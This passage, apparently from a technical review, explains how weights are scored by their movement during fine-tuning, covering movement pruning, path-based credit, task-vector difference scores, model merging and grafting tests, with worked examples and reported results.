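This is the weight's change multiplied by the average of its starting and final values, divided by η. The table shows this score for five weights, in units of 1/η.

| Weight | Before | After | Change τ | Movement score | Rank by movement | Rank by final magnitude |
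|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.055 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.15 | +0.10 | 0.010 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.045 | 5 | 3 |
| D | −0.02 | 0.08 | +0.10 | 0.003 | 3 | 5 |
| E | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

A, B, C and D all moved by 0.10, but their scores are very different. A's score is 5.5 times B's only because A started larger. D's score is even lower because D stayed close to zero throughout. Its score fell by 0.0002 as the weight moved to zero and rose by 0.0032 after the weight crossed it. If a weight went from −0.05 to 0.05, its score would fall and rise by equal amounts and come to 0, the same as E's, which never moved.

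When a change is small compared with the weight, the term w_0 · τ dominates, contributing 0.050 of A's score of 0.055. The movement score is then roughly the task vector entry multiplied by the pre-trained value, so it doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning from that of pre-training.

C has the lowest score. Suppose C links the word "cheap" to a negative verdict, and the new task is to judge reviews of discount shops, where "cheap" is often praise. Fine-tuning weakens this link, which may be one of its most useful changes. Reverting C to 0.50 would make the model mistake "cheap" for criticism again. But C scores lower than E, even though reverting E changes nothing.

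The low score is easier to defend for pruning, since setting C to zero moves it in the same direction as fine-tuning did. But it moves C four times as far as fine-tuning did, and the new task may need a weak link rather than none. To look for learned changes, one could rank weights by the absolute value of the movement score, which puts C second, though the order would still depend on how large each weight was before fine-tuning.

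### Why starting from a pre-trained model makes a difference

Lubana and Dick (2020), in *A Gradient Flow Framework For Analyzing Network Pruning*, published a close relative of this identity. They studied gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The squared-step term then vanishes, and a weight's squared value changes at the rate

d(w²)/dt = −2 · w · G

The movement score is half of this rate, added up over training. Lubana and Dick studied the rate at a single moment because many pruning methods rank weights by the absolute value of w · G. They concluded that such methods remove the slowest-changing parameters, though strictly these are the parameters whose squares change most slowly. A weight close to zero, such as D, can move quickly while its square hardly changes. In an appendix, they expanded a single step of ordinary stochastic gradient descent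 and dropped the squared step because it becomes negligible at small learning rates.

The experiments used image classifiers that started from random weights and were pruned early in training. In nearly every comparison, removing the filters (groups of weights) with the smallest magnitude gave better accuracy than removing those with the smallest |w · G|, though the gap was rarely much more than a percentage point. When a ResNet-56 network lost half of its filters over 25 rounds, its accuracy was 68.8% with magnitude and 67.7% with |w · G|, compared with 71.0% for the unpruned network.

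A side result helps explain why magnitude works better there than in fine-tuning. Lubana and Dick found an average correlation of 0.994 between the size of each filter and its distance from its random starting point. Random starting values are close to zero, so a large weight has moved a lot. Setting w_0 to zero in the identity gives S ≈ w_T²/2η, so ranking by movement score is then the same as ranking by magnitude. The two rankings differ only when the starting weights are large, as they are in a pre-trained model.

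Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, had already compared magnitude with growth in magnitude. They trained four small image networks from random weights, removed the lowest-scoring weights, reset the others to their initial values and trained again, repeating the cycle many times. The best two of the nine scoring rules were final magnitude and "magnitude increase", which is a weight's final absolute value minus its initial one. Magnitude increase matched final magnitude and sometimes did significantly better, which is roughly what the identity predicts for networks whose weights start near zero.

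Magnitude increase always has the same sign as the small-step movement score, but it isn't multiplied by the weight's size. A and B would both score 0.10, D would score 0.06, and C would score −0.10. Zhou and colleagues also tested a rule they called "movement", which ranks weights by how far they moved in either direction. Despite the name, it is a difference score, unrelated to the sum of weight-gradient products.

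Zhou and colleagues also ran an experiment that is relevant to weights like C. They suspected that zero is a good value for pruned weights because training was already moving many of them toward it. To test this, they set a pruned weight to zero only if it had shrunk during training, and otherwise froze it at its initial value. When pruning was light, this worked about as well as zeroing all the pruned weights, and when pruning was heavy, it worked better. The reverse, zeroing only the pruned weights that had grown, worked worse than choosing at random which ones to zero. This is some evidence that shrinking weights are good candidates for removal, at least in small networks trained from scratch.

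### An estimate of what zeroing would cost

Each product in the movement score also has its own meaning, which comes from a method for pruning before training. *SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) multiplies each weight w by a variable c, so that c = 1 leaves the weight unchanged and c = 0 removes it. Comparing the loss at the two settings shows exactly how much removing the weight changes the loss. But this takes a separate pass over the data for each weight, and a network may have millions.

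SNIP uses the slope instead. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to c at c = 1 is w · G, and one forward and backward pass gives it for every weight. Extending that slope to c = 0 gives an estimate:

loss after zeroing − loss now ≈ −w · G

Movement pruning also adds this amount, scaled by α, to a weight's score at each step. The movement score is therefore a running total of estimates of how much the loss would increase if the weight were set to zero.

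SNIP computes the weight-gradient product once, on randomly initialized weights and a single batch of about 100 images, and ranks weights by its absolute value. Lee and colleagues wanted to keep any connection with a strong effect on the loss, good or bad, because training could still adjust it. Movement pruning keeps the sign and adds up the products while the weights train. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) also needs a score that works without further training, so it uses SNIP's criterion to look for circuits, small parts of an image network that preserve one of its features.

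The slope can give a badly wrong estimate of how much zeroing a large weight raises the loss. In the two-weight layer before fine-tuning, w2 is 0.1 and its gradient is −0.4, so the estimated increase is 0.04, close to the true increase of 0.045. For w1, the gradient is 0, so the estimated increase is also 0, but zeroing it raises the loss from 0.08 to 2.08. Earlier training had already found the best value for w1, so the loss is flat around w1 = 2.0, and the slope there gives no information about the loss far away at zero. A well-trained network is likely to have many weights like this. Pruning methods that use curvature, such as the one by Kurtic and colleagues, are designed for this case.

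A movement score of 0, like E's, is therefore not evidence that the weight is unnecessary. In movement pruning, the mask partly corrects for this, as it did for w1.

### When weights do not move

The identity assumes that every gradient in the score also moves the weight. This assumption fails for a weight outside the mask, which stays fixed while its score keeps changing. Sanh and colleagues omit the mask "for simplicity" when they interpret the score as movement, but this can make a large difference. When w1 gained 4.0 points in a step outside the mask, the identity would have given it 0.

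Most weights spend much of a heavy pruning run in this state. In *Pruning Pre-trained Language Models Without Fine-Tuning*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out that a removed weight's score rises when the gradient would push the weight from zero towards its stored value.

Jiang and colleagues then asked whether the weights need to move at all. Their method, Static Model Pruning, freezes every weight in BERT and trains only the scores, which become

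S = −w · Σ G_t

Joniak and Aizawa chose movement pruning for their search for gender bias because it can score weights while they are frozen, whereas magnitudes can't change if the weights don't. When weights are frozen, their squared magnitudes don't change, so the identity can't be used to predict which weights will score highly.

The scores still selected good masks. With 3% of the weights remaining and no distillation, the frozen version reached an F1 of 81.0 on SQuAD and an accuracy of 80.6% on MNLI. Hard movement pruning, which also ranks weights within each matrix, has published results of 76.3 and 76.1%. Jiang and colleagues reached 85.7% on MNLI with half of the weights remaining, using distillation and dividing the sparsity among layers differently. A fully fine-tuned BERT reached 84.5%. They report beating magnitude pruning at light sparsity levels too. The weight-gradient product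 can therefore work for light pruning, and movement pruning's poor results there probably have more to do with how it trains the weights and scores together.

Freezing may not be the reason for the improvement. Jiang and colleagues compared their method with the movement pruning results reported in the original paper, but their method also added a penalty on the scores and built the output layer from BERT's word embeddings. With distillation and 10% of the weights, the frozen version reached at best 87.2 on SQuAD, slightly below the 87.5 that Lagunas and colleagues got from movement pruning with 6%. Still, pruning with frozen weights works about as well as pruning while all the weights can move. Weights therefore don't have to move for a method to find a good pruning mask, and a high score from a masked run is weak evidence that fine-tuning changed the weight.

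### Dividing the fall in loss among the weights

To find the weights that did the learning, it is more natural to multiply the gradient by the step than by the weight. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, used this product to help a network learn several tasks in a row without forgetting the earlier ones. A small step changes the loss by approximately the sum of G · d over all weights, so each term is one weight's share of the change. Adding up a weight's shares over training gives its path-based credit:

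credit = −Σ G_t · d_t

If the steps are small enough, the credits of all the weights add up to the total fall in the loss. The formula does not include the weight's own value, so A and C receive the same credit if gradients of the same size moved them in opposite directions, and E receives none.

For plain gradient descent the credit takes a simple form, because the gradient is −d/η. As *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) points out, each weight can then estimate its importance by adding up its squared updates. With the learning rate included, the credit is Σ d_t²/η. The identity for the movement score subtracts this same sum, so

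movement score = (w_T² − w_0²) / 2η − credit / 2

Of two weights with the same starting and final values, the one with more credit has the lower movement score.

The squared updates are a weakness of the method because, in practice, the gradient comes from a random batch of examples, and the method uses the same noisy gradient to set the step and to judge it. Under plain gradient descent, the product G · d can then never be positive, so every step appears to help, even one that is pure noise. Zenke and colleagues acknowledge that noise typically makes the credits too large.

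*LCA* (Lan, Liu et al., 2019) avoids this problem by using the gradient over the whole training set at each step, so a step that raises the training loss counts against the weight. It also corrects for curvature by averaging the gradients at the start, middle and end of the step, counting the middle one four times. In the first step of the two-weight layer, w2 moves by 0.2 with a starting gradient of −0.4. The product of the two gives a fall in loss of 0.08, but the loss actually falls by 0.06. The gradients at the three points are −0.4, −0.3 and −0.2, and multiplying their weighted average of −0.3 by 0.2 gives the correct fall of 0.06.

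In small image networks trained from scratch, Lan and colleagues found that between 50% and 58% of the weights reduced the loss in an average step, and nearly all the others increased it. Individual weights switched between helping and hurting, and most helped in only about half of the steps. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, weights changed direction every 6.7 steps on average, and the first and last layers increased the loss over training as a whole. The network learned because the helpful movements slightly outweighed the harmful ones. If fine-tuning is similar, the distance a weight travels is poor evidence of what it contributed. Lan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning. Computing gradients over the whole training set at every step is also practical only for small and medium-sized models.

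Zenke and colleagues decide how strongly to protect a weight from later training by dividing its credit by the square of its net change, plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. If two weights each have a credit of 0.01 and moved by 0.1 and 0.2, their importance is 1.0 and 0.25. The weight that moved less receives more protection because a small shift could undo its contribution. For a simple bowl-shaped loss in which the weights don't interact, this ratio is proportional to the curvature.

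*Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) still uses the method, multiplying the gradient of the current task's loss by the step the weight actually took. That step also reflects penalties for forgetting and a limit on the gradient's size, so credits can be negative. The implementation sets negative credits to zero so that a new task cannot weaken the protection left by earlier ones.

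Path-based credit also depends on the order in which the weights moved. Take again the layer that starts at (2.0, 0.1) and learns a single example with inputs (1, 1) and target 2.5. Training ends at (2.2, 0.3), and the loss falls from 0.08 to 0. If both weights move together in tiny steps, each receives a credit of 0.04. If w1 moves first and w2 follows, w1 receives 0.06 and w2 receives 0.02, although the final model is the same. Reverting either weight raises the loss by 0.02 in both cases. The credits therefore can't be recovered from the initial and final checkpoints alone.

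## How are weights scored from the difference between two checkpoints?

Movement scores and path-based credits need gradients from every training step, which developers rarely save. But developers do publish checkpoints, and two checkpoints are enough to compute a task vector. A difference score is any score computed from that vector. The simplest uses only the task vector, while others also use the starting weights, a second task vector or a set of gradients.

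The table lists five difference scores, starting with the one that needs the least information. For each weight, τ is its entry in the task vector and w0 is its starting value. The function abs is the absolute value, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero.

| Score | Formula | Extra information |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute change | abs(τ) | None |
| Relative change | abs(τ) / (abs(w0) + ε) | Starting value |
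| Row or channel norm | Square root of the sum of τ² over the row or channel | Layout of the weight matrix |
| Sign agreement | 1 if τ and a reference have the same sign, otherwise 0 | Another task vector or a gradient |
| Curvature-weighted change | ½ · H · τ² | Curvature H of the loss |

### Absolute and relative change

Absolute change ranks weights by how far they ended up from their starting values. Weights A to D in the previous section all score 0.10, and E, which never moved, scores 0. Unlike the movement score, absolute change doesn't penalize C for shrinking.

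Relative change is 0.2 for A and C, 2 for B and 5 for D, so it ranks D above A, while the movement score ranks A above D. Neither adjustment for size is easy to justify when the aim is to find learned changes, because a change of 0.10 alters the layer's output by 0.10 times the input whether the weight started at 0.50 or at −0.02. Ranking by relative change also puts weights that started near zero at the top. Relative change makes more sense for comparing whole layers whose weights differ in typical size.

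Absolute change is the usual choice in model merging, which combines several fine-tuned models into one by adding their task vectors to the shared starting weights. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) first trims each task vector by keeping the 20% of entries with the largest absolute values and setting the rest to zero, which returns those weights to their starting values. On average across eleven language tasks, models with trimmed task vectors did about as well as models with complete ones.

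That result comes from (IA)³, which freezes the network's own weights and trains only small vectors that rescale its activations, so it doesn't establish that 20% is enough when fine-tuning changes every weight. In the same models, Yadav and colleagues also flipped the signs of entries among the largest 20% or 30%. Performance fell as they flipped more of these, while flipping entries among the rest had little effect. Flipping an entry moves the weight twice as far as reverting it does, so the small changes hardly mattered even when they had the wrong sign.

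### Change per row or channel

Networks compute with whole units, such as neurons and attention heads, so a researcher may want one score per unit. The norm of the changes in a row of a weight matrix summarizes how much fine-tuning altered the weights that compute one output. Longer rows tend to have larger norms, so one can divide by the square root of the number of weights in the row to compare layers of different widths.

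The norm of a row's changes doesn't measure their combined effect on the output. If only one weight in a row of 100 rises by 0.10, the norm of the changes is 0.10. The norm is the same if all 100 weights rise by 0.01. But if every input is 1, the output rises by 0.10 in the first case and by 1.0 in the second.

One can also choose units by what they do on the task. *CASS* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) scores a feed-forward neuron by its average absolute activation on task examples, multiplied by the norm of its outgoing weights. It scores an attention head by how much more the head contributes on one task than on average, then reverts the changes in low-scoring neurons and heads. In a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, the remaining changes had a recovery ratio of about 89%, averaged over coding, mathematics, instruction following and safety. In the 0.5-billion version, the ratio was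 about 68%.

The score does not use the task vector, so it can select a highly active neuron that fine-tuning did not change. Its selections are still useful. Li and colleagues compared these masks with random masks of the same structure and size, and filtering task vectors with the score-based masks improved merging on every benchmark in that comparison. The random masks gave no consistent improvement and made one merged model worse.

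### Comparing changes across tasks

Suppose three tasks changed the same weight by +0.05, +0.01 and −0.04. A plain average gives +0.007, which is much smaller than most of the changes. After trimming, TIES-Merging adds the entries to get +0.02 and takes the sign of that total. It then averages only the entries with that sign, which gives +0.03. A single task vector has no conflicting signs to resolve, so only trimming and a weighted sum remain. *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024) uses this reduced version to merge a language model into a vision-language model.

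A conflict in sign does not show that either change is useless. For each of three tasks, Yadav and colleagues compared ten BERT checkpoints that different people had fine-tuned on that task. Signs conflicted about as often within a task as between different tasks. Yadav and colleagues suspect that many subsets of weights can do the same job, so separate runs may push the same weight in opposite directions.

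Another use of several task vectors is to recover one task's changes from a merged model. Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression*, call their method TALL-masks. Let τ_t be task t's change to a weight and τ_sum the total of all the tasks' changes to it. The mask can either keep τ_sum or replace it with zero. Keeping it misses the task's own change by abs(τ_sum − τ_t), and dropping it misses by abs(τ_t). The mask therefore keeps the weight if

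abs(τ_t) ≥ λ · abs(τ_sum − τ_t)

With λ = 1, this picks whichever option is closer to the task's own change. Wang and colleagues tune λ between 0.2 and 0.6 for each task. Smaller values select more weights.

The term on the right is λ times the combined change from all the other tasks. With λ = 1, a change of 0.02 passes if the other tasks' changes add up to 0.01, while a change of 0.10 fails if they add up to 0.30. A tiny change also passes if the other tasks did not change the weight. The mask marks weights where the merged vector is a good substitute for the task's own vector, which are not necessarily the weights that matter most to the task.

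The rule recovers tasks very well. Wang and colleagues merged 20 image-recognition tasks in two sizes of CLIP and compared TALL-masks with masks that keep the top 10% of weights by magnitude.

| Average accuracy on 20 tasks | Smaller CLIP | Larger CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Separate fine-tuned models | 91.3% | 94.7% |
| TALL-masks | 90.6% | 93.7% |
| Magnitude masks, top 10% | 75.3% | 91.6% |
| Merged model without masks | 60.6% | 74.0% |

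The magnitude masks don't account for interference from other tasks, which probably explains much of the gap in the smaller model. They also always select 10% of the weights, whereas λ determines the size of a TALL-mask, so the comparison doesn't control for mask size.

Absolute change works better when each task keeps its own values. Wang and colleagues also trimmed the separate task vectors to fit the same storage budget as their masks. By their storage formula, that leaves about 16% of each vector for 8 tasks and 8% for 20 tasks. In the smaller CLIP, trimming lowered average accuracy from 92.8% to 91.3% for 8 tasks and from 91.3% to 83.4% for 20 tasks. Fine-tuning updated all the weights of these models' image encoders except the classification layer, so this is better evidence for trimming than the (IA)³ result.

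Wang and colleagues call a weight "selfish" if only one task's mask selects it and "catastrophic" if none does. Removing the changes to both kinds of weight raised the larger merged model's accuracy from 74.0% to 78.9%. *Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough* (2026) also uses a consensus mask, which keeps a weight only if enough task-specific masks select it.

A control experiment in the same study casts doubt on the idea that each task has its own fixed set of weights. Wang and colleagues divided the weights at random into eight equal groups and trained each of eight tasks on one group only. The separate models reached 89.8% accuracy, three points below ordinary fine-tuning. A model can therefore learn a task by changing almost any large set of its weights. Merging these models still lowered accuracy to 68.8%, although no two tasks had changed the same weight.

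### Agreement with a new model's gradient

A gradient can also serve as the reference for sign agreement. Suppose a user wants to apply a task vector from an old pre-trained model to a newer version. To first order, adding an entry τ to a weight changes the new model's loss by g · τ, where g is the new model's gradient for that weight. The loss falls only if τ and g have opposite signs. In *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025) keep only the entries that meet this condition. They estimate each gradient's sign by taking the majority sign across a few labelled examples.

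The experiment moved task vectors from one CLIP model to a new one with the same architecture but different pre-training data. The task vector from actually fine-tuning the new model served as an ideal reference. The table gives average accuracy on five image tasks. The new model scores 54.5% without any task vector and 94.7% with full fine-tuning.

| How the mask treats each entry | Gradient from one example per class | New model's own task vector |
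|---|---|---|
| Keep it if the signs agree | 64.5% | 85.7% |
| Give it the reference's sign | 64.2% | 92.9% |
| Scale it by both magnitudes | 54.7% | 55.3% |

Choosing signs at random gave 54.5%, so dropping part of the vector does not by itself explain the gain. The best result in the table came from combining the magnitudes of the old model's changes with the new model's signs. It was within two points of full fine-tuning, so the magnitudes transfer well enough once the signs are right.

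Rinaldi and colleagues conclude from the last row that magnitudes are specific to each pre-trained model. The formula for that mask suggests a simpler explanation. It multiplies each entry by

max(0, tanh(τ · r))

where r is the corresponding value in the reference. Fine-tuning ran for 2,000 steps at a learning rate of at most 0.00001, so few weights can have moved by much more than 0.02. The product of two such changes is at most about 0.0004, and for small numbers tanh returns almost the same number. The mask thus shrinks even the largest updates by a factor of more than a thousand, and the overall scaling factor, which goes no higher than 1, can't restore them. This would explain why accuracy stays near the untouched model's level even with the ideal reference. The experiment is good evidence for using signs when moving between models, but it doesn't show that a sensible magnitude score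 would fail.

### What reverting a weight costs

The loss itself gives a criterion for judging these scores within a single fine-tuned model. Take a weight that ends training with gradient g and curvature H, the rate at which its gradient rises as the weight increases. Reverting it moves it by −τ. Approximating the loss by a parabola around the weight's final value gives

change in loss ≈ −τ · g + ½ · H · τ²

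Near the end of training g is small, which leaves ½ · H · τ². In the two-weight layer, both curvatures are 1 and w2 changed by 0.4, so the formula predicts that reverting w2 will raise the loss by ½ × 1 × 0.16 = 0.08. Setting w2 back to 0.1 raises the loss from 0 to exactly 0.08.

Ranking by absolute change is therefore sound if curvature is similar across weights, or higher where the changes are larger. Otherwise the ranking can be wrong, as with these two weights.

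| Weight | Change τ | Curvature H | Cost of reverting |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Q | 0.02 | 20 | 0.004 |

P changed five times as much as Q, but reverting Q raises the loss four times as much as reverting P, because Q's curvature is 100 times P's. The increase in loss scales with the square of the change, so reverting P would raise the loss more only if Q's curvature were less than 25 times P's.

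The gradient term can matter too. Training makes g small only for the loss it minimizes, and only if it runs long enough. Researchers often test an edited model on something else, such as new questions or harmful requests. If P's gradient on such a test is 0.1, the first term is −0.01, ten times the size of the second, and reverting P lowers the loss. A similar effect may explain why accuracy improved when Ye and colleagues reverted the largest changes in their models.

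The formula also leaves out interactions between weights. Reverting weights i and j together adds another term to the change in loss, H_ij · τ_i · τ_j, where H_ij is the rate at which one weight's gradient changes with the other weight. In the earlier layer that learned a single example, both weights rose by 0.2 and H_ij is 1. Reverting either one raises the loss by 0.02, but reverting both raises it by 0.08, twice the sum of the separate increases. If one weight had risen by 0.2 and the other had fallen by the same amount, reverting either would still raise the loss by 0.02, but reverting both would leave it unchanged. A method that reverts millions of weights based on their individual scores ignores a very large number of these terms.

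### Fast Fisher Grafting

Measuring the curvature of billions of weights is expensive, but the Adam optimizer already stores a rough substitute. For each weight it keeps v, a running average of the squared gradient. Mahdavinia, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging*, use it in a method called Fast Fisher Grafting, which scores each weight by

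score = τ² · v

The method keeps the highest-scoring changes and reverts the others. The score approximates, up to a constant, how much reverting a change would hurt the network's performance, if the network's outputs respond almost linearly to small weight changes late in training and its predicted probabilities match the true ones.

Mahdavinia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, separately for mathematics, coding and following precise instructions. They compared Fast Fisher Grafting with ranking by absolute change, with both methods keeping the same share of the task vector. Their method always did at least as well, and its advantage was largest when few changes were kept. With 1% to 5% of the changes, it scored 10 to 16 percentage points higher on IFEval, a test of instruction following. With 20%, the coding model solved 83.4% of the problems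 in HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 78.8% for the complete fine-tuned model.

The estimates of curvature vary enough to make such a difference plausible. In one attention matrix, the largest was about 10,000 times the smallest. With a gap that large, reverting a change in the weight with higher curvature can raise the loss as much as reverting a change 100 times larger in the other weight. Most pairs of weights are much closer in curvature.

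The two scores also select changes in different parts of the network. Absolute change kept more of the changes to attention's query and key matrices, which determine the words a layer draws information from, while Fast Fisher Grafting kept more of the changes to the value and output matrices. When each method kept 40% of the mathematics model's changes overall, absolute change kept between 28% and 55% of the changes in each matrix. Fast Fisher Grafting kept between 1% (in the first layer's query matrix) and 82% (in the fifth layer's value matrix).

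Both methods kept the most changes in the middle layers and fewer at either end. The paper's measurements show that Fast Fisher Grafting kept the fewest changes in the early query and key matrices, although the abstract describes its masks as concentrated there. The changes it kept in those matrices are concentrated in a few rows and columns. In four query matrices near the two ends of the network, it reverted more than 85% of the rows completely.

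This pattern partly reflects the model that all the specialists started from. In the attention layer that Mahdavinia and colleagues examined, the curvature estimates of the mathematics and coding models differed by less than a factor of 5 for almost every weight, although the estimates within each model spanned a far wider range. The factor v therefore mostly reflects a weight's general sensitivity, and the differences between tasks must come largely from τ.

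The advantage over absolute change was less clear in merging. When Mahdavinia and colleagues averaged five task vectors filtered by Fast Fisher Grafting, the merged model scored 0.560 on average, against 0.551 without filtering and 0.565 for TIES-Merging. Also weighting the average by curvature raised the score to 0.582. The method needs Adam's running averages, which developers seldom publish and which take up 29.9 GB for this model. Compressing them to 12.6 MB lowered the best merging score only slightly, to 0.571.

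### Which two checkpoints to compare

A difference score combines the effects of all the training between its two checkpoints. Subtracting a base model, which has only had pre-training, from its chat version captures instruction following, style and safety training together. If these came in separate stages, the task vector is the sum of the stages' vectors. Suppose one weight rose by 0.10 during instruction training and by 0.01 during safety training, while another rose by 0.05 during instruction training and fell by 0.05 during safety training. Their total changes are 0.11 and 0, although safety training moved the second weight five times as far as the first.

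Training a model on one skill also changes it in other ways. Mahdavinia and colleagues' coding model scored 78.8% on HumanEval, but their mathematics and precise-instruction models scored 70.0% and 68.8% without the coding data. Their general-instruction and knowledge models scored zero. All the models started from the same base model, so the zeros may reflect answers in the wrong format more than an inability to program. In that case, much of the coding model's task vector encodes how to format an answer, and a high difference score does not specifically identify the weights responsible for programming ability.

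A checkpoint from immediately before the training of interest gives a narrower comparison. Li and colleagues, for example, started from Qwen2.5 models that could already follow instructions and trained specialists from them, including one for safety. Subtracting the starting model leaves out its earlier instruction training and any safety training it had already received, so the task vector contains only what the new stage added.

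When no such checkpoint exists, a researcher can fine-tune two copies of the same model on data that differ only in the behaviour of interest, then subtract one set of weights from the other. This largely cancels what both runs learned. But separate runs also differ by chance, as the sign conflicts between BERT checkpoints for the same task suggest. Training another pair on identical data with different random seeds shows how large a difference chance alone produces.

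## Do high scores mark the weights that carry a newly learned task?

A high difference score doesn't show that the task depends on a weight's change. Researchers test for this by editing the top-scoring weights as a set. Copying their fine-tuned values into the original model, called grafting, tests whether those changes are sufficient for the task. Resetting them to their original values in the fine-tuned model tests whether the changes are necessary. Both tests need a comparison with randomly chosen weights, because random sets often do well too.

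### Recovery ratio and matched random control

Suppose a pre-trained model answers 50% of a task's questions correctly and the fine-tuned model answers 90%. A researcher grafts the top-scoring 5% of the weights, and accuracy rises to 86%. The recovery ratio is the share of the gain that this model retains:

recovery ratio = (edited − pre-trained) / (fine-tuned − pre-trained) = (86 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.90

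The researcher then grafts a random 5% of the weights instead and gets 78%, a recovery ratio of 0.70. Almost any set of that size would have given most of the 0.90, and choosing weights by score adds only the remaining 0.20.

Some papers report the edited model's accuracy as a share of the fine-tuned model's. Here that share is 86/90, or 96%, which looks better than 0.90, but the pre-trained model already reaches 56% on the same measure.

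A matched random control has the same number of weights as the tested set and the same spread over layers. If high-scoring weights cluster in the middle layers and the random ones don't, a difference in accuracy may come from the choice of layers alone. Even with a matched control, weights with high difference scores have moved further than the random ones. If the top 1% moved ten times as far as the average weight, grafting them copies in 10% of the total movement, while grafting a random 1% copies in about 1%. Higher accuracy than the control then shows that large changes matter more than small ones, which is useful but unsurprising. To show that the tested weights matter for some other reason, the control would also have to match the size of their changes.

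A fair test also compares high-scoring weights with a random set at several set sizes. If each set contains half of all weights, the random set may recover nearly the whole gain, so even a good score could barely improve on it. If each contains only a handful, both may recover nothing.

### Grafting with learned masks

Panigrahi and colleagues introduced the term "skill localization" to describe the search for weights that carry a fine-tuned task. They worked with RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT, and 13 tasks, including judging sentiment, sorting news by topic and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned the model on each task with plain stochastic gradient descent, using 64 or 4,096 examples per answer category, and repeated each experiment on five random samples of the training data.

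The obvious candidates were the weights that had moved most. Grafting these alone worked poorly when the set was small, so they became the starting point for a learned mask. In the main experiment the initial mask selected the most-moved 0.001% of the weights, fewer than 850. A trainable number S for each weight then determined how far to flip its entry in the mask:

m = initial × (1 − σ(S)) + (1 − initial) × σ(S)

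At first σ(S) is close to 0 everywhere, so m nearly equals the initial mask. As an entry of S grows, the matching entry of m moves from 0 towards 1, or from 1 towards 0. Gradient descent adjusted S for 100 steps to lower the task loss, while the pre-trained and fine-tuned weights stayed fixed. The short run kept the mask small, at no more than 0.01% of the weights.

A little algebra shows what this procedure looks for. A grafted weight equals w0 + m · τ, where τ is its entry in the task vector, so the slope of the loss with respect to m is

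G · τ

where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the grafted weight. In movement pruning the corresponding product is G · W, because that mask switches between the weight and zero. The grafting mask switches between the fine-tuned and the pre-trained value, so the weight's own size drops out. The optimizer favours a change if it points against the gradient, the same condition that Rinaldi and colleagues used to choose entries for a new model.

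A learned mask also has an advantage over any score computed once, because the optimizer recomputes the gradient after every step with the selected changes already in place. If two changes have the same effect, including one reduces the gradient for the other, so the mask can leave out the other, whereas a ranking by size would include both.

With 4,096 examples per category, grafting fewer than 8,500 weights selected by the resulting masks kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's score on every task. The average was 91.3% on single-sentence tasks, against 92.0% for the fully fine-tuned models, and 80.9% on two-sentence tasks, against 84.3%. With 64 examples per category, three tasks fell slightly short of the 95% level, keeping 93% to 94%.

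These percentages refer to accuracy, not to the gain from fine-tuning. For four tasks, Panigrahi and colleagues also report grafts that use random masks or masks that select the weights with the highest Fisher information. Fisher information is roughly the average squared gradient, measured here on the pre-trained model. All masks in the table cover 0.01% of the weights.

| Task | Fully fine-tuned | Learned mask | Fisher mask | Random mask |
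|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, accuracy | 92.3 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 77.8 |
| AG News, accuracy | 92.7 | 91.1 | 80.3 | 65.8 |
| QNLI, accuracy | 88.0 | 84.7 | 65.1 | 50.7 |
| QQP, F1 | 79.6 | 76.3 | 57.0 | 51.6 |

Random masks a hundred times larger scored at most two points higher, so the scores in the last column must be close to those of the pre-trained model. With these scores as the baseline, the recovery ratios for the learned masks are about 1.01, 0.94, 0.91 and 0.88. These ratios are lower than the shares of accuracy on three of the four tasks, but still high. Random masks of the same size recover essentially nothing, so the choice of weights accounts for nearly all of the effect.

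The Fisher masks recover about 0.90 of the gain on SST-2 but only 0.19 on QQP, so a weight's sensitivity before fine-tuning does not reliably predict where a useful change will occur. The Fisher and learned masks share between 8% and 11% of the weights that either one selects, far more than the 0.005% or so that two random masks of this size would share.

Panigrahi and colleagues report that the initial mask, made up of the most-moved weights, tended to agree with the final one in many entries. But if a final mask holds 8,500 weights, at least 90% of them must come from outside the initial 850. A high difference score can thus help start a search, even though the top-scoring weights alone don't recover the task.

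The selected weights clustered in the middle layers for most tasks. Most belonged to the value matrices of attention, the first matrix of each feed-forward layer or the LayerNorm parameters, which rescale activations. Grafting only the biases did not work, even though training only the biases, a method called BitFit, matches full fine-tuning on these tasks. Training a set of weights can therefore be enough to learn a task even if those weights don't contain what ordinary fine-tuning learned.

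Retraining supports the same conclusion. Panigrahi and colleagues started again from the pre-trained model and trained only the weights in the QNLI mask, which gave an accuracy of 87.4%, compared with 84.7% for the graft. The graft's values come from a run in which every other weight was changing too. When the other weights are returned to their pre-trained values, slightly different values for the masked weights work better.

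### What the other changes did

Even if 0.01% of the changes are enough for the task, the remaining 99.99% still affected the model. On two-sentence tasks, the average gap between the fine-tuned models' confidence and their accuracy was 13.2 percentage points, and grafting reduced it to 3.6. The full models fitted their training examples perfectly and were often confident in wrong answers.

Grafted models also did better on unfamiliar data. The table shows results for a model that learned QNLI, the task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, and was then tested on judging whether one statement follows from or contradicts another.

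| Changes kept | QNLI | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 84.7 | 71.8 | 80.1 |
| 1% | 86.5 | 70.6 | 74.8 |
| All | 88.0 | 65.7 | 62.1 |

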